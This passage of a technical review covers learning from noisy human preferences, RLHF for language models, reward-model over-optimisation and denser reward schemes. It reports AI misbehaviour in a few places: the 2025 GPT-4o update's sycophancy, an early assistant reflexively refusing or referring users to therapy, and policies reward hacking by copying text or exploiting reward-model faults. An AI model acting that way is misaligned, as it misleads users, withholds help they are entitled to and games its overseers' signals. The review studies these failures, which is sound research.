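Cheng and colleagues also tested RUNE, whose exploration bonus had helped it outperform PEBBLE when the teacher made no mistakes. With wrong labels, RUNE's average was below PEBBLE's on all six tasks. The same happened to two other methods designed to need fewer labels, probably because each label has more influence when there are fewer of them. An exploration method that improves results with perfect labels may therefore lose that advantage when people make mistakes.

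### Errors that follow a pattern

RIME assumes that wrong labels contradict the general pattern in the data. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the errors have a pattern of their own. They flipped labels for particular kinds of pairs, such as clips that look alike or differ greatly in joint torque. In other versions, they flipped the labels of the pairs whose predicted rewards were closest, or combined these rules. The table shows RIME's average returns when 30% of labels were wrong.

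| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips with close predictions | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Every error pattern in the table did more damage than random errors on Cheetah and Quadruped, but none did on Walker. Across the three robots, eight patterns and four error rates, RIME's average was lower than with random errors in 65 of 96 cases.

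A filter can fail when the errors fall on the closest pairs. If the reward model gives both clips a nearly equal chance of being preferred, a wrong label has a loss of only about 0.7, so RIME accepts it. All the labels in that group are wrong, so no correct labels offset them. As the model learns from them, it may start to favour the wrong clip and give correct labels a higher loss.

The usual way of choosing questions could add to this problem. Programs often ask about pairs on which the reward models disagree, and *B-Pref* found that these pairs include more near-ties. Asking about them worked well when the teacher labeled near-ties as ties, but a person who guesses instead would make most of their errors on the near-ties.

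The evidence that simpler methods outperform RIME is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues write that a method without a filter can do better "in the majority of settings". In their figures, RIME came first among four methods in 6% of settings on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25% of settings, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. On Walker, RIME's average was also higher than PEBBLE's in 20 of 28 settings with patterned errors.

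RIME was designed to handle random errors, so its results with them are a greater concern. On Walker with 30% random errors, Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. With the same budget of 1,000 labels, Li and colleagues obtained 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but the two RIME results differ too much for chance alone to explain. Details of the set-up probably matter, so developers can't count on gains as large as those first reported.

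Li and colleagues also chose the weights in their combined rules after trying several, which may exaggerate how harmful such errors usually are. They remedied errors on similar clips by giving those comparisons less weight in training, but this requires knowing what kind of mistake people are making.

### When patterned errors do less harm

Errors that follow a pattern can also do less damage than random ones. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. It was wrong 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. An agent trained on its answers reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors reached −2,237 (closer to zero is better).

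Most of the wrong answers were about pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. Ranking two such pictures wrongly does little harm if the clear cases are ranked correctly. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the same model was wrong equally often, but the agent failed. The model sometimes failed to detect the ball when it was already in the goal.

### When people contradict the task reward

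Simulated errors are useful only if people make similar ones. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their Atari contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Robotics researchers have since reported much higher rates, but they count every disagreement with the task reward as a mistake.

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to help train a backflip, giving them no guidance beyond the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted the hand-written reward from 2017. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, examined human labels for two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues treat these contradictions as noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's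 performance on these datasets.

Random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why labels contradict the reward 60% of the time, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would contradict it only half the time. With 100 labels, 60% is at the edge of what chance could produce, but with 1,000 it would be far outside that range. If the excess over 50% is real, people were responding to something that often conflicts with the task reward.

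The backflip also suggests that some disagreements were not random. If 40% of the students' 100 labels had been wrong at random, the labels would have conveyed at most about three bits of information in total, which seems far too little to describe a backflip. Yet a robot trained with RIME on these labels learned to do several backflips in a row. The students may have disagreed with the formula mostly on close pairs, or they may have judged the movement by a different standard. The formula is also imperfect, since the 2017 team found that the backflip it produced was less elegant than the one people taught.

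The pen results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues' agents scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, which seems surprisingly high given that most of the labels were wrong. But the training also pushed the policy towards copying the recorded actions, which could have produced good behaviour whatever the labels were. Training the same agent on shuffled labels would show how much the human answers contributed.

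Researchers could distinguish mistakes from labels that reflect a different standard by showing people the same pairs again and comparing different people's answers. Answers that change from one day to the next are probably mistakes. If most people consistently give the same answer and it contradicts the task reward, they may want something else, or something in the clip may mislead them all. If they want something else, a filter such as RIME's could do harm by discarding or reversing the labels that express it.

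### Irrelevant information in the observations

Even correct labels can teach the wrong reward if the agent observes many things unrelated to the task. Suppose a person compares ten pairs of clips, and the robot also records 1,000 random numbers in each clip. Each number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being higher in the preferred clip all ten times, so at least one of the 1,000 will probably match every answer by luck. The reward model could then learn to predict the preferences from that number.

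Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* by giving simulated robots extra inputs that were random numbers. If 90% of the inputs are noise, for instance, a robot with 20 useful inputs also receives 180 useless ones.

R2N ("robust to noise") limits how many inputs can affect the reward model. At the start, it removes a random 80% of the connections between the inputs and the network's first layer. After every 100 training updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number of new ones where they would reduce the loss fastest. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow stronger and survive, while those to random numbers tend to stay weak and be removed. R2N does the same to the networks that choose and evaluate the agent's actions.

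Adding R2N to PEBBLE, RUNE and a third preference-based method improved both final performance and learning speed in the noisy tasks. Applying it only to the reward model, or only to the agent's other networks, worked significantly less well. Irrelevant inputs therefore made it harder to learn both how to act and what people prefer. An agent trained on the task reward would also have more difficulty learning how to act. Muslimani and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered according to the true reward, and explicitly excluded wrong labels from their study.

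## Language models, from summaries to chat assistants

In robotics, researchers can check people's labels against a task reward. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, so people's judgements are often the only standard for text. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied RLHF to large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By 2022, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were using it to train general-purpose assistants.

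### Demonstrations, rankings and practice

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the pipeline in its best-known form. They started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, and turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The training had three steps:

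1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modelling.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. **Policy optimisation.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model gave each complete answer one score, and the policy-gradient algorithm PPO adjusted the model to raise that score.

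Ranking saves reading time because a person can read a prompt once, rank nine answers, and produce 36 pairwise comparisons. But those comparisons are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them in with all the others, the reward model overfitted (fitted its training data too closely) after a single pass. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

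Most of the ranked answers came from the model after the first step, and the rest came from later versions. An Atari agent trained on early labels alone would probably have failed, but the language model started from a much better position. GPT-3 already wrote fluent sentences, and the demonstrations taught it to attempt the task, so two of its answers usually differed in ways that people could judge. Pretraining and demonstrations together played roughly the same role as the expert's recordings in Montezuma's Revenge.

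### The penalty for drifting

In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The last term, weighted by γ, keeps the language model good at predicting text from its original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered the language model's scores on some academic tests.

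The middle term, the KL penalty, is the same penalty for drifting that appears in the objective behind DPO, with π_SFT, the model after supervised fine-tuning, as the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's first study of this kind, set β to 0.1 for news summaries, on a scale where the starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. If training makes a summary 1,000 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69.

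Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model has learned from, and it encourages the policy to explore instead of settling on one kind of answer. Splitting the logarithm separates the two effects:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}=-\beta\log\pi(y|x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)$$

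The first part on the right rewards the policy for answers it rarely gives, much like the entropy bonus in the 2017 robot experiments. The second part rewards it for answers that were likely under the starting model, which discourages very new ones. The penalty therefore favours variety among answers the starting model might already give. A developer could add the same penalty to any reward, so any exploration it produces does not come from human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues give exploration as a reason for the design and do not report it as an experimental result.

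### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. People picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough for judges to prefer the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

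The researchers also trained a model on a ready-made reward for cheerfulness, a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. Judges preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. Both rewards scored every continuation, so human feedback helped because it was closer to what the judges wanted, not because it was denser.

The same classifier served as a simulated teacher for a smaller model. With 20,000 to 60,000 answers, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the classifier, and early in training the model sometimes improved faster with the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues connect this with the 2017 study, in which some robots learned better from a learned reward than from the true one.

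The model mostly learned to copy, and its summaries were less successful than their ratings suggested. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. After 60,000 labels, judges preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

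Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Of 30 summaries checked for each model and dataset, the model trained on human preferences produced 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

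Labelling continued while the policy trained, as it had in 2017, which made quality control harder. By the time the researchers identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Continued labelling seemed to help with summaries. For Reddit, judges preferred the resulting model to one trained using only labels of the starting model's output, by 64% to 36% in the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%). Continued labelling made no difference for the two style tasks. The researchers caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

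### Closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers, collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, giving detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often labellers agreed with the researchers. They released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better than both. Part of the feedback-trained models' advantage came from having learned to write longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred the larger one's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

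The study also compared the learned reward with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When the researchers repeatedly sampled summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and much lower than when they selected by the learned reward. This is good evidence that human feedback can replace a faulty reward. It has little to do with sparsity or random noise, because ROUGE scores every summary and always gives the same summary the same score.

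The reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

The labels took thousands of hours. The researchers could not spend the same effort on collecting high-quality demonstrations, so, as with the 2018 Atari experiments, nobody knows whether demonstrations would have been a better use of the labellers' time.

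### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any request. Contractors preferred answers from its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, over those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

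Demonstrations account for part of this improvement. A fairer measure of what the rankings added is that InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned only the quirks of a small group of people. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Contractors who had supplied no training labels also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Both groups of contractors came from the same companies, however, so a fault common to such workers could have gone unnoticed.

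### What the robustness experiments tested

The online encyclopedia that credits RLHF with better robustness and exploration cites a study of Anthropic's assistant as evidence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. People chatted with the model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

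By robustness, Bai and colleagues mean that the reward model keeps agreeing with people about replies unlike those it learned from. They tested this as follows:

1. They divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each.
2. They trained a policy to score well on the first reward model.
3. During training, they also scored the policy's replies with the second reward model, which had no influence on the training.

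The two scores rose together at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the first reward model began to score the policy higher than the second did, because the policy was exploiting faults specific to the first model. The gap appeared later or stayed smaller when the reward models were larger. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive, because the scores would not reveal a fault that both reward models shared.

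The experiment measured how far a policy can pursue a learned reward before the reward becomes unreliable. Its main finding was that RLHF becomes less robust as scores rise. It didn't compare RLHF with any other kind of training, so it can't show that RLHF makes an agent more robust. It also involved no task reward, whether sparse or noisy.

The study's repeated data collection comes closer to exploration. For about five weeks, the researchers had labellers compare replies from newly trained models, and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. To test the benefit, they trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons of an early model's replies, and another on the same number split equally among replies from the early model, replies picked as the best of several samples, and replies from the weekly models. Labellers clearly preferred the second assistant.

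This supports continued labelling, as the Atari experiments did. A better policy gives better replies, and people's comparisons of those replies train the reward model to distinguish good replies from very good ones. This distinction gets harder to make as quality rises. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the early model's replies and 67% for the weekly models' replies.

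But better data isn't evidence of more exploration. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF would reduce exploration, because it tends to make a model's replies less varied, which would limit what labellers see. To compensate, the researchers showed labellers several versions of the model at once. Neither the robustness tests nor the weekly collection measured exploration, and the paper's table of contents lists no experiment that did.

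One of the paper's conjectures also suggests a limited role for exploration. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several samples from an unchanged model has a similar effect. They suggest that training in this range may make the model give good replies it could already produce more often, rather than teach it new skills.

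### How often people agree

Without a task reward to count mistakes against, researchers measure how often two people make the same choice.

| Study | Whose judgements | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | Best of four | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with labellers, cheerfulness | Best of four | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with labellers, Reddit summaries | Best of four | 46% |
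| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | Better of two | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with labellers | Better of two | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers with one another | Rankings | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with labellers | Better of two | 63% |

People guessing at random would agree 25% of the time on the best of four and 50% on the better of two, so the figures for the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

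Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two people then agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and 63% to about 25%. These estimated error rates for text labels are considerably higher than the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for Atari. But the assumption of one right answer is doubtful, since people may want different things from a summary or a chatbot.

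Bai and colleagues found some evidence that a reward model averages out label noise. They had researchers judge about 320 pairs that crowdworkers had also labelled. The largest reward model, which had learned only from crowdworkers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model that reproduced all of the crowdworkers' random mistakes should have done no better than an individual crowdworker. But the difference was small, and the sample may have been unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

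### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training a policy too hard against a reward model can produce bad behaviour, even when the reward model predicts people's choices well. An early version of Anthropic's assistant told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their harmlessness labels, for which labellers had picked the more harmful of two replies. The assistant could learn from these labels what to avoid, but not how to respond well to a difficult request. It could easily score well by refusing or referring the user elsewhere.

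Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it with human judges by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed each to optimise the reward model's score further. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually those the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

Measuring the whole curve this way takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results.

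They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the learned reward scores highest. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the true score rises, reaches a peak and falls.

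Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the true score peaks at 1 when this equals 4, which happens when *n* is about 147. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a true score of only 0.66, although the learned reward is higher. The larger search is more likely to find an answer whose learned reward is far too high.

Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the policy's true score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

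None of this required label noise, since every label matched the true score. The reward models went wrong because they had learned from a limited number of examples. Gao and colleagues also work out what random error in the learned reward would do by itself. If the learned reward is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then an answer with a learned reward of *x̂* has an expected true reward of

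$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Noise of this kind makes high-scoring answers look better than they are, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. It therefore can't explain why the true score eventually falls. The true score falls only if the errors become larger or more systematic in the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

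*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

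### With a third of the labels flipped

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and tested it with wrong labels.

They start from a simple selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers is on average at most √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. This limit grows slowly, from 3.0 for 100 answers to 4.3 for 10,000. To choose a good answer, a policy must be free to move away from the starting model, and it needs information about which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues prove that the improvement in true reward is at most

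$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *K* is the smaller quantity in the brackets, the policy can benefit from a larger *K*. If the other quantity is smaller, increasing *K* brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

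To test the part about labels, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the smaller models to select among them. The best true reward they could reach grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of labels. As *M* grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log *M*) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

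They then added noise by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted, with the curve explaining 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation in the results for the two reward model sizes they tested this way, compared with about 99% without noise. For the smaller model, a slightly different curve, proportional to log *M*, fitted the noisy results marginally better.

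Each pair had only one label, and each answer appeared in only one pair, so the noise could average out only because the reward models learned what good answers have in common. This supports pooling more strongly than a majority vote on the same pair would.

Flipping a third of the labels may still make the results worse. The researchers fitted the curve's height and steepness separately for each condition, so a curve can fit well even if noise has lowered all the results. In their theory, the guaranteed improvement depends on how noisy the labels are.

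The noise was also favourable because it fell mostly on close pairs, as the training loss assumes. The robots that did so badly with 30% wrong labels had far fewer labels, and their errors were as common on clear-cut pairs as on close ones. Aouad and colleagues did not test errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. They also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as what to test next.

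### An update that pleased users too much

A consistent error reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

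The update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

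A small bias in feedback can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer gets a reward about 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the other by *e*², or about seven.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials tend to favour models trained to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

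### AI judges

AI feedback has replaced some human labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model supply the harmlessness labels, using a short list of written principles.

An AI judge can apply the same standard to every pair, which should reduce random label noise. But any bias it has, such as a preference for long answers, then affects every label, and there may be no disagreement between judges to reveal the problem.

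Human preferences have become one source of reward among several. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, its reward signals in 2025 covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for its models, and whether users liked them. A program can check some answers, such as the result of a calculation, but not whether a reply is tactful or a story enjoyable. Bai and colleagues had expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements like these, where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

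## Sparse rewards in language-model training

A reward model scores every answer a chat assistant gives, good or bad, so training doesn't stall for lack of any reward, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. But the score usually comes only once per answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write the reward for the *t*-th token of an answer *y* with *T* tokens as

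$$r_t=\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a 300-token answer, 299 tokens receive no score from the reward model. The KL penalty applies to every token, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it contains no information about how to raise that score.

Whether this reward is sparse depends on what counts as an action. If the whole answer is one action, every action receives a reward, but if each token is an action, nearly all tokens receive none, and the training algorithm has to work out which ones deserve credit. For example, when an answer contains nine correct sentences and one false one, a low score doesn't show which sentence caused it.

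### How one score reaches every token

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, handles this with a value function. Lambert describes it as an extra copy of the language model that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. Leaving out the KL penalty and discounting, PPO compares successive predictions *V* and combines the differences into an advantage for each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\lambda^{\,k-t}\,\delta_k$$

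λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and the prediction after the last token is zero. In one of Lambert's examples, the final score is 0.73 and the predictions along the answer are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. With λ at 1, each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that token, so the first token gets 0.28 and the last gets 0. With λ at 0, the advantage is the change in prediction from one token to the next, so the first token gets 0.10.

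The quantity δ has the same form as a reward shaped by Ng and colleagues' method, with the predicted score as the potential. PPO therefore already turns the single score into a dense signal, but the signal's quality depends on how accurate the predictions are. Lambert notes that researchers haven't settled on a good way to learn a value function from a language model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward *r_i* with the group's average:

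$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A false sentence in an otherwise good answer therefore becomes more likely along with the rest, unless similar sentences turn up more often in the group's worse answers.

### Redistributing the score

Chan and colleagues divided the reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. Most language models use attention weights to compute their output, and these weights determine how much each token contributes at a given stage. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they receive 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

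Chan and colleagues use Ng and colleagues' theorem to argue that splitting the score into shares doesn't change which policy is best. A simpler reason is that the shares add up to the original score, so every complete answer gets the same total as before.

They compared three ways of paying out the same score. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
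|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly achieved most of the gain, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues then lengthened the film reviews from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160, which makes a reward at the end sparser. Ordinary RLHF became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found, while both ways of spreading the score remained stable. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the delay itself, which makes the value function harder to learn. However, they didn't search extensively for settings that might have stabilized ordinary RLHF.

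A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, so an automatic judge also compared the dialogue models' answers. It chose those of the model trained with attention-based rewards 69% of the time. The experiments didn't include a policy larger than seven billion parameters.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a badly scored answer gets part of the penalty. *RED* (2024) avoids this by rewarding each token according to how much it changes the reward model's score. If one token raises the unfinished answer's score from 0.2 to 0.6 and the next lowers it to 0.1, their rewards are 0.4 and −0.5. The method requires the reward model to score unfinished text sensibly, although people usually judge complete answers.

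### Marking the sentence that is wrong

Developers can ask people for more detailed feedback instead of extracting more detail from a single score. Wu and colleagues tried this on two tasks.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-2 was trained to continue text without producing toxic language. An existing toxicity detector supplied either one reward at the end or a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence produced. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. Rewarding each sentence also reduced toxicity faster and kept the text more fluent. Since the same detector supplied both rewards, this is good evidence that a denser reward helps by itself, at least for continuations of up to 48 tokens.

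The second task was to answer questions from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information, and three reward models learned to detect these faults. The same workers compared pairs of answers to train an ordinary reward model. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

The model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than the one trained on comparisons. Workers judging overall quality preferred its answers 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But the denser feedback may not explain this modest advantage. The ordinary reward model correctly predicted only 57% of workers' choices, barely better than guessing, while the reward model for missing information correctly predicted 71% of its comparisons. Workers also agreed more about specific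 faults than about whole answers, so the detailed feedback probably had less label noise too.

Separate rewards can also lead to reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the model copied large parts of the passages, which raised its score for completeness and made its answers about three-quarters longer.

### Grading each step of a solution

Solutions to mathematics problems divide naturally into steps. Judging every step is called process supervision, and judging only the final result is called outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats comparisons of whole answers as an extension of outcome supervision, because they also don't show which step is wrong.

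In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions written by a language model. People marked the steps in order as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and stopped at the first mistake. A reward model learned to predict the labels, and a solution's score was the probability that every step was correct. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.60. If the chance for one of those steps is 20% instead, the score falls to 0.13.

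"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a reward model trained on human labels for each step of a solution to pick the best of many solutions. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the solutions it picked were correct 78.2% of the time. On newer exam questions in mathematics and science, they were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

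The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. The large reward model replaced the human labellers, and only the kind of label varied. Labels on each step worked best, followed by the large model's labels on whole solutions. Labels from checking the final answer worked worst, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

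This shows that step labels produce a better grader, but not that a policy learns better from rewards at each step, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. An earlier study they cite, by Uesato and others, found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on school arithmetic.

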